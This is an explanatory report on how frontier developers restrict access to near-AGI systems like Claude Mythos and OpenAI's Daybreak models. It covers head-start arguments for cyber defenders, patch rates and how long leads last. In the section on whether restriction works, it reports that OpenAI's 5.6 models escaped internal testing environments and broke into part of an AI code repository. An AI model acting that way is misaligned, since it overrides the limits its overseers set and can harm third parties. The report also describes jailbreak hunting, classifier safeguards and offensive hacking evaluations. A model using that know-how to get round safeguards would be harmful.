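# Governing near-AGI systems held by a single developer: restricted access, concentrated power and dependence

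## What a near-AGI system is and who holds one

A near-AGI system is an AI system that matches skilled people at most but not all intellectual work. It falls just short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine with the general mental abilities of a human. In December 2026 the systems closest to this description come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three are frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest existing level of capability. Each keeps its best models on computers it controls and decides who may use them. Governments have begun to contest those decisions. In June 2026 a US order led Anthropic to take its newest public model offline for almost three weeks.

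### What counts as AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that could perform almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded what is now Google DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. People now use it for various kinds of highly capable systems, so those who agree on everything a system can do may still disagree about whether it is AGI.

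Legg now uses a scale with three levels, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole human range, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence goes beyond that. Legg also proposes a test in which a system must pass all the typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its every detail must search for months without finding a weak point. This is harder than the word "minimal" suggests, because a system fails if there is even one ordinary task it cannot do.

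Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, reserves the term AGI for something close to Legg's full AGI. In a January 2026 interview with the newsletter Big Technology, Hassabis said AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all", including the ability to invent a breakthrough conjecture as opposed to proving one. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes a test for this, in which a system is trained only on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If a system could do whatever an ordinary competent adult's mind can do but had never had an original idea in physics, Legg would count it as minimal AGI, while Hassabis would not consider it AGI.

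OpenAI defines AGI differently. Its Charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Because the Charter says "most", a system could meet this definition but not Legg's if it still failed at things any adult can do. A system can therefore meet the various definitions in more than one order.

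People disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believes the company has reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials. Less than two weeks later, Shane Legg called such declarations premature (CNA, *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*).

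Test scores did not settle whether Astra was AGI. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI agent in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions and tests whether it can work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 99.9 percent in a custom setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, but the same model scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup, which wipes that reasoning after every move. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. Burnell and colleagues argue for evaluating the whole system, including tools and memory, because that is what people will use. They concede that a model then seems to become more intelligent when somebody builds better software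 around it.

Researchers have tried to measure progress towards AGI rather than argue over its definition. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose comparing a system on each with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. A system that scored above the median on all ten would be close to Legg's minimal AGI. One that scored at the 99th percentile on all ten would be closer to Hassabis's standard, though a practical sample is unlikely to include anyone of Einstein's ability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, uses the well-educated adult as its standard and weights ten domains equally. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57 percent on this scale, and long-term memory storage was among its weakest areas. GPT-5 has since been superseded,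 but later models still have uneven abilities.

Researchers call a system "jagged" when it performs far above most people in some areas and below them in others. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who tests new models, used a working definition of AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer. By that standard, he judged Anthropic's November 2026 model "almost" AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, with gaps no longer due to simple errors. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new institute's directors, including Legg and Hassabis, wrote in September that current systems still fail at some basic tasks and that they expect those gaps to close soon.

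"Near-AGI" fits this situation, and it is probably a more useful category than "AGI" for questions of control. A model that can break into well-defended computer networks concerns a government whether or not it could have discovered relativity. If a law took effect only when "AGI" arrived, the developer and the regulator would be left arguing over which definition applied.

### Weights, hosted access, safeguards and internal use

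A developer trains a model by feeding text, code and images into a very large network of simple mathematical operations. An automatic procedure adjusts the network's numbers a little at a time to improve its predictions, and further rounds of training reward the model for completing tasks. This takes enormous computing power. To train Astra, OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialized chips on which AI runs, at a site in Texas. After training, the developer usually stops changing the numbers. In February 2026, Hassabis described current models as trained and then "frozen" before deployment, and said their inability to keep learning from experience was one of the things that separate them from AGI, according to Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*.

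A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Weights that were expensive to train can be copied for little money, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the developer. They can also retrain it to remove its protections, and nobody can recall the copy. Some developers publish their weights so that others can run and modify their models. The leading companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret, so their control of those models depends on controlling the files that contain the weights.

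Outsiders use such a model through hosted access. A customer sends a request over the internet, and the developer or a cloud company working with it runs the model and returns the answer. Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends to Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable model for cybersecurity and biology, and $40 for every million that the model produces. By default, it requires customers to let it keep Mythos data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Because every request passes through machines that the developer controls or contracts for, the developer can watch how people use the model, change the price, swap one version for another, or cut a customer off. Restricted access is a stricter arrangement in which only the developer, or users it has approved, can use the finished model.

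Developers add safeguards by training models to decline certain requests and by running separate programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous exchanges or pass them to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, while Mythos goes to vetted security teams and life scientists. Mythos scores 75.3 percent on a test of scientific research tasks and Fable scores 74.6 percent, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. A user who finds a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that slips past the safeguards, can therefore get some of the restricted model's capabilities from the public one.

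Rules about who may buy a model do not restrict the developer's own use of it inside the company, which can begin long before release or happen without one. OpenAI held Astra back for additional safety testing and had the model throughout that delay, while the public did not. It later abandoned the planned rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, but cancelling a launch does not delete the model's weights. OpenAI also says that Astra is its first model for which other models played a significant part in supervising the training. That is an early step toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors with less and less human involvement.

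### One system, or one level of capability

The phrase "held by a single developer" has two meanings that are easily confused. It can mean that one company has exclusive control of a model's weights. This is true of every closed model, is normal in the industry, and can last as long as the company keeps the weights secure. The phrase can also mean that no rival has a system of equivalent capability, which is much rarer and ends when a rival catches up.

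Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, came closer than most models to having capabilities that only one developer held, but how close depends on the task. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects the scores from Anthropic's own tests. On multi-step coding, the model scored 82 percent against 75.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On graduate-level science questions, its lead was negligible, at 94.5 percent against 94.3 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The case for sole possession rested on cybersecurity, where the model found thousands of serious flaws on its own, including one that had gone unnoticed in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. But the article's cybersecurity benchmark compares the model only with Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6, so it is hard to tell how far it led other companies'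 models.

By September, OpenAI also had a model that it rated as potentially able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that OpenAI restricted those abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Although a second company now had such a model, outsiders still needed a company's permission to use the capability.

A customer who is refused access can switch to a rival that sells an equivalent system, though switching takes money and time. If no rival has one, the developer has full gatekeeping power, which is the ability to decide who may use a system that others need.

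### The frontier in December 2026

No company leads on every kind of work. Anthropic's newest model, sold as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, scores 49.1 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, a software-writing test, against 42.8 for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini leads on business workflows with 53.9 percent to Fable's 51.4, and the three are within three points of one another at reading charts. These figures come from Anthropic, whose comparison leaves out OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, so they don't show who is ahead overall. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scores 41.3 percent, about double Astra's 20.8, but that still leaves most of the work undone. Individual examples give a better sense of what these systems can do. One Useful Thing reports that Fable, given one prompt, worked out how to control a small keyboard that had no public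 instructions for this and wrote six games for it. It also reports that Fable, asked to start a business, screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a sales newsletter. Business Standard reports that Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine inside Google's browser, during OpenAI's testing.

### The Mythos case and four separate questions

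In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale and gave it to Project Glasswing, a consortium of companies and other organizations, so they could repair their software before others had such a tool. On June 9 Anthropic released the safeguarded Fable 5 to the public. Three days later the US government barred non-citizens from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations once the government approved.

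These events raise four connected questions. The first is who may use such a system, such as vetted defenders, citizens of one country or anyone who pays. The second is what power the developer gains by making that choice and by having the system to itself while others wait. The third is what happens to people, firms and countries that build their work on a system and then lose it through a decision they had no part in. The fourth is how governments and other institutions should respond when capabilities change faster than they can adapt.

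Progress on one of these can set back another. Wide access leaves the developer less room to decide who gains an advantage, but it also makes more people depend on one supplier. The June order both curbed a developer and cut off its customers. All of this is harder because a legislature may need years to pass a statute, while Anthropic went through four versions of Mythos between April and November.

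## Restricting access and the head-start argument

Where no law settles who may use a near-AGI system, the developer decides, and can restrict access to varying degrees. Anthropic and OpenAI defend their restrictions mainly by arguing that people who protect computer systems need time with a dangerous tool before attackers get it. Whether this head start works depends heavily on how fast people fix software, and Anthropic now publishes figures on that.

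### From internal use to open sale

The strictest option is internal use only. OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra internal in August 2026, delaying its release after safety tests showed critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A slightly looser option is to give a few vetted partners access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A developer can also sell one model with different safeguards to different customers, so that a bank's security team and an anonymous subscriber get different answers to the same request. In a staged release, the developer starts with a weaker version or a small group and widens access as it learns how people misuse the model. Under open sale, anyone who pays gets the same model on the same terms.

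OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator far weaker than today's models. It published a small version in February, held back the rest because of the danger of disinformation and spam, and released the full model in November. The researcher Toby Shevlane later introduced the term "structured access" for offering a model's capabilities through a controlled interface, so that the developer can enforce rules, watch for abuse and revoke access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) places this idea among several attempts to move beyond a simple choice between open and closed models.

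A developer that sells access to anyone still keeps the controls that come with hosting the model. It gives them up only if it publishes the weights, and others can then remove the model's protections cheaply. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose weights Meta had published, for less than $200 of computing.

### Project Glasswing

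Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing together on April 7, 2026. On the launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company argued that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that such abilities would soon spread to developers who might not handle them safely. One of its examples was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the dangerous uses, so it gave the model to selected defenders first and did not plan to offer it for general sale.

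The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, a rival frontier developer. OpenAI was not a partner. The software developer Simon Willison wrote at the time that it would be good to see OpenAI join, since its models were already strong at this work. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

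Partners could use the model on their own systems and on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in source code and finished programs, secure individual devices, and run penetration tests, which are authorized attacks that test a system's defenses. Anthropic covered up to $100 million of usage. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, about three times what Anthropic charged for Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

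Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on May 22, reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

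Outsiders cannot check most of the ten thousand flaws, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. A separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects gives some idea of how far to trust such counts. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its findings there as high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of these and judged 90.6 percent to be real, but only 62.4 percent to be as severe as the model had estimated. If the partners' total rests on similar ratings by the model, it should be reduced by a similar proportion, which would still leave a very large number of serious flaws.

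On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose organizations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. The new group included organizations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had barely covered. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

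### One model with two sets of safeguards

A week later Anthropic moved from choosing partners to selling the same model in two forms. Fable 5 went on general sale, while Glasswing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5. Programs called classifiers monitor Fable's traffic. When they flag a request as concerning hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It also said it had deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, so the older model answered most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones. The classifiers also scan for distillation, which means training a rival model on a stronger model's answers.

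Anthropic can remove each set of safeguards separately. In Mythos 5, it removed those on hacking. It also planned a version for selected biologists that would remove the safeguards on biology and chemistry but keep those on hacking. Anthropic can therefore vet users for the specific capabilities their work requires, and a laboratory can study proteins without receiving a hacking tool.

In August Anthropic added another arrangement, in which a customer's security product runs Mythos in the background and returns only a suggested patch or an alert. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that most of the risk comes from direct access, because a person who can type requests can steer the model towards an attack. Someone who receives only patches has much less ability to do this, though the patches also reveal where a program's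 flaws are.

By October the private list of partners had become a standing application system. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins and analyzing malicious software. Individuals can apply with identity documents, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access permits writing attack tools and is open only to organizations, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access covers tests on systems like power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users per organization. Anthropic reviews each application for this tier with the US government, and it moved the Glasswing members into it. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and attacks that cause physical damage, among other things.

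### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI arrived at a similar structure but relies more on retraining the model. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same requests at different levels of access. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write a working attack on a published flaw. The version for verified defenders wrote the attack but declined to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, available only to a small group, built a tool for doing that and tried it on a local test copy. OpenAI said it had trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more skilled.

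In August OpenAI named the two restricted levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the separate filters around the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test built from advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack. The general model completed 1.5 percent of them with the filters on and 2.0 percent with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent. The test covers only the riskiest kind of request, and Blue users can do much ordinary defensive work. But Blue access barely helps anyone who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable, because the general model is trained to refuse such requests even without the filters.

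Daybreak is also larger than Glasswing was. By September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), it committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, which it aimed to have used within six months. But in November it opened GPT-6 Cyber, the most capable version, to only some of its Red customers.

### The head-start argument

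A head start, in this context, is the time between defenders' first use of a dangerous capability and its arrival in other hands. Anthropic wrote in August that Glasswing had given defenders "a window of time", and OpenAI speaks of a "defender's window" that is closing. Their common argument has four premises:

1. The capability is dangerous in general hands.
2. Restriction keeps it from attackers.
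3. Defenders use the time to repair their software.
4. The time is long enough for those repairs to matter.

If any of these is false, restriction still costs the excluded users something and buys little safety in return.

### Would general access be dangerous?

DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's warnings with OpenAI's over GPT-2 and finds elements of a publicity stunt in both. Society adjusted to GPT-2's successors without the disaster OpenAI had feared, and a company gains attention by calling its product too powerful to sell. These are reasons to want evidence from outside the company, but they don't show whether the warning about Mythos was wrong.

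Some outside evidence seemed to weaken Anthropic's case for withholding Mythos. The security firm AISLE gave small, cheap models with published weights the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that these models recovered much of the same analysis. Fort concluded that the advantage lies more in the system experts build around a model than in the model itself. If that is right, attackers already had most of what Anthropic was withholding.

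However, AISLE had made the task much easier than the one Mythos faced. Semgrep, another security company, reports in *Needles and haystacks* that it gave several models the entire file containing one of the flaws, as Anthropic had done with Mythos, and none found it. Given only the faulty function, the models came closer but were still unreliable. They succeeded consistently only when the request described how the flaw worked, which requires having already found it. Both firms sell security tools and have an interest in the answer, but Semgrep's experiment is closer to an attacker's real situation.

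The stronger evidence of danger concerns exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Anthropic had its models attack Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The Decoder, covering AISLE's work and a second replication, noted that neither ruled out an advantage for Mythos in exploitation, but it expected that advantage to shrink. On balance the danger looks real, but it lay more in building attacks than in finding flaws, and it was new in April only in that respect.

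### Does restriction keep the capability from attackers?

Unapproved users gained access to Mythos Preview within weeks. Fortune (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, described a group that had been using the model continuously since its release and included a worker at an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model partly from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training startup. It had not used the model for attacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating. The group apparently reached a running copy and did not take the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access after finding out. But only about 50 organizations had access at the time, and each new partner adds its own staff and contractors.

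Jailbreaking the public version is another way around the access restrictions. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. They found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic conceded that preventing all such jailbreaks is probably impossible. It accepts some leakage and aims to make each jailbreak slow and expensive enough that the company can notice the abuse before it spreads.

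Neither measure affects other companies' models. In May, only five weeks after Glasswing began, Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that the same institute had judged the two models comparable at this task. GPT-5.5 was on general sale. This weakens the premise considerably but does not refute it, because OpenAI's ordinary version refused to write attacks. An attacker had to get past those refusals, as a Fable user would have to a month later.

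Restricting who can use a model also does not prevent the model itself from escaping. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing CyberScoop, reports that OpenAI's 5.6 models escaped from internal testing environments over the summer and broke into part of a major online repository of AI code. No attacker had to obtain access for this to happen, so even internal use, the strictest form of restricted access, does not protect against the model's own actions during testing.

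Restricting access makes misuse harder and keeps out casual attackers. It probably does less against a patient group with a contact inside a partner organization, or against a state that can develop similar tools itself.

### Do defenders repair what they find?

Fixing flaws takes much longer than finding them, at least in open-source software. Somebody must confirm that a flaw is real, write a report, and wait for the maintainers, who are often volunteers, to design a patch. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. Anthropic tracks this process on a public page. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the page's early figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to other security specialists, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them. The closest comparison is Patch the Planet, a project in which OpenAI and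 the security firm Trail of Bits write and test patches before approaching the maintainers. Its results appear in OpenAI's *Daybreak*.

| Open-source flaws | Reported or found | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all severities, May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic, high or critical only, May 22 | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Anthropic, all severities, November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| OpenAI and Trail of Bits, late 2026 | 1,885 | 458 | 24% |

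These rows measure slightly different things. Anthropic counts flaws it has reported and fixes maintainers have released, while OpenAI counts everything its search found and fixes maintainers have accepted. Anthropic's share is probably too low, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Also, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports were sent without an independent check, so some describe flaws that do not exist. Still, OpenAI's higher share is what one would expect if the labor of writing patches is scarce, since its project produced 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458.

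Anthropic also said in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. This is hard to reconcile with the table unless the average covers only patched flaws. It would then reflect the flaws patched quickly and exclude the large majority still unpatched.

Repairs are also delayed before maintainers learn of a flaw. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 had gone through this review and reached the maintainers. The security company VulnCheck, looking at an earlier, smaller backlog, expected other researchers with AI tools to find many of the same flaws during the wait, and worried that attackers would too.

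A released patch doesn't end the danger either, because it protects only the machines that install it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can then attack every system that hasn't yet updated. Anthropic's page counts a flaw as patched when the fix is released, so even the 12 percent figure overstates how much of the danger has been removed.

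Companies that own their code patch flaws much faster. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker public model. Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they could find a flaw, fix it and ship the result without asking anyone outside the company.

### Is the time long enough?

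Suppose, for illustration, that defenders repair 20 percent of the remaining flaws each month. After one month 80 percent remain, and after two months 64 percent remain (80 percent of 80 percent). At a monthly repair rate *r*, the share left after *t* months is (1 − *r*)^*t*, which at 20 percent gives 51 percent after three months and 26 percent after six. Defenders repair the most flaws in the first month, and fewer each month after that, because the same rate applies to a smaller remainder.

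Anthropic's open-source figures allow a rough estimate of the actual repair rate. Between May 22 and November 2, maintainers patched another 532 flaws, or about 99 a month. Over the same period, the number of reported but unpatched flaws rose from 1,499 to 4,458, an average of about 3,000. Maintainers therefore repaired about 3.3 percent of the unpatched flaws each month. At that rate, 90 percent would remain after three months and 82 percent after six. The undercounting described above also affects this estimate, but even if the true rate were twice as high, two thirds would remain after six months.

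How much this matters depends on the length of the head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. After twelve months, 7 percent of the flaws would remain at the illustrative rate and 67 percent at the estimated rate. If the head start was closer to five weeks, as the example of GPT-5.5 suggests, most flaws would remain at either rate.

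In the developers' defense, the percentage of flaws repaired is a crude measure of danger. Defenders can repair the worst flaws in the most widely used software first, so the first 10 percent of repairs may remove far more than 10 percent of the risk. Anthropic chose its partners on this basis, and it sends the most severe findings to reviewers first. Even a short head start is also better than none. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview openly in April, attackers and defenders would have started on the same day, with over 99 percent of the model's early findings unrepaired.

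However, an attacker often needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Discovery also continues during the head start, and it has outpaced repair in open-source projects, where the backlog of known, unpatched flaws roughly tripled in five months. Reports of these flaws are confidential at first, but under the industry's usual rule the finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it. The rule is meant to pressure slow vendors, and it works less well when a volunteer receives dozens of valid reports at once.

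The argument therefore holds up well for companies like Mozilla and Cloudflare, which have the staff to act on what they find. It is weak for much of the open-source software those companies also depend on, where faster repair would help more than longer secrecy. At a repair rate of 3.3 percent a month, extending a head start from six months to twelve lowers the unrepaired share from 82 to 67 percent, whereas raising the rate to 10 percent would lower it to 53 percent within the original six months. Both developers have put some money toward this. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund in August for groups that patch open-source software or automate the work, and OpenAI says its support for open-source security totals $17 million.

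### Defenders left off the list

Anthropic itself estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. At the time, about 200 organizations had Mythos Preview. Everyone else had to defend their systems with weaker models. Axios reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading companies' models, because a request to test a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from a system's owner or an attacker.

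Some security researchers argue that restricting access gives attackers the advantage. They told TechCrunch, according to The Vanguard USA, that an attacker can download a model with published weights and remove its protections so that it never refuses a request, while a defender in Daybreak Blue must work within OpenAI's limits. The argument is strongest if open models are nearly as good as restricted ones. Semgrep's results suggest that they were not in the spring, at least at finding flaws in unfamiliar code, but each new open release makes that comparison less reliable.

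The developers' main answer has been to widen the list and to put the model inside products that do not require a vetted user. This suits a water utility or a small hospital, which wants its systems repaired and does not need an attack tool. It helps less with the independent researchers who have long found many of the world's software flaws. Under Anthropic's October rules, individuals can get only Defense Access, but writing exploits requires the Red Team tier. Small testing firms can apply for that tier, but one without an established industry credential must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent client work. In the autumn, Anthropic was taking longer than its two-week target to review these applications because it had received so many.

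## How long one developer can stay alone at the front

A head start ends when another developer offers the same capability with fewer restrictions. Its length therefore depends on the first developer's lead, which is the time between its best system and a rival's equivalent. Since the start of 2025, leads among released models have lasted between eight days and about seven months. A lead would become a lasting monopoly only if something stopped rivals from catching up as they have so far. The main candidate is AI that does the research needed to build its successors.

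### Measuring a lead

Released models are the easiest to compare because anyone can test them, but this comparison misses the models developers keep to themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published scores for well over a hundred models up to August 2026, but not for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. OpenAI led that list from December 2025 until Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Anthropic already had Mythos Preview for the last two of those months, so the public ranking may have shown the wrong leader.

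No company is ahead on every kind of work, either. A lead in computing capacity is different, because it affects what a developer can build next. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5 times a year, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Together, these trends multiply a developer's effective computing power by about 13.5 a year. At those rates, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in about 11 months. If the rival added no chips, better algorithms alone would get it there in about 25 months. These results are rough because the growth rates are from early 2025, but they suggest that a large shortage of chips delays a rival by a year or two and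 does not shut it out.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index scores models' general ability on a single scale. It combines more than fifty benchmarks, according to Globaia, a site that charts the data. The top score rose by 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then it has risen by about 14 points a year.

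In November 2026 Epoch scored Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra's 169. At 14 points a year, a five-point lead is worth a little over four months. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, and Epoch found that the two models roughly tied.

At its usual pace, the industry would take four months to cover five points, but Anthropic was alone at the top for eight days. OpenAI could not have trained GPT-6.2 Astra in that time, so it almost certainly had the model, or something close to it, when Fable 5.2 went on sale, and Anthropic's true lead may have been close to zero.

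The conversion from points to months also depends on how fast scores rise. At the older pace of 6 points a year, five points would equal ten months. The top score rose 11.5 points in the five months between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, and at that pace five points would equal about two months. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent interval for a leading model typically extends about three points either way, equivalent to two and a half months.

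Even a precise score would omit most of what a government or a customer wants to know, including which tasks the leader can do that the follower cannot, and what the work costs. OpenAI's own figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 percentage points ahead of Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about a twentieth of the cost per task. A buyer with a limited budget might therefore consider Astra clearly ahead, even though the index shows a tie.

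Globaia's index records 12 changes of leading developer between March 2023 and November 2026, or about one every four months. OpenAI held the longest lead, which began with GPT-4 and lasted almost a year. It led again for about seven months in 2025, while Google's two leads that year lasted 16 and 23 days.

### One skill from April to December

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' hacking ability on simulated company networks throughout this period. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and planted weaknesses. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next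 best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also finished the network The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic then pulled ahead again without announcing a new model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a newer version of Mythos Preview that finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No earlier model had finished Cooling Tower.

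AISI therefore spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder test network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says the network has separate corporate, management and research areas, and the model has to gain administrative control of the research area. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would do this. The results came out on December 1.

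| Model | Released or announced in 2026 | Simulated network | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 7 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | no separate release | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
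| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

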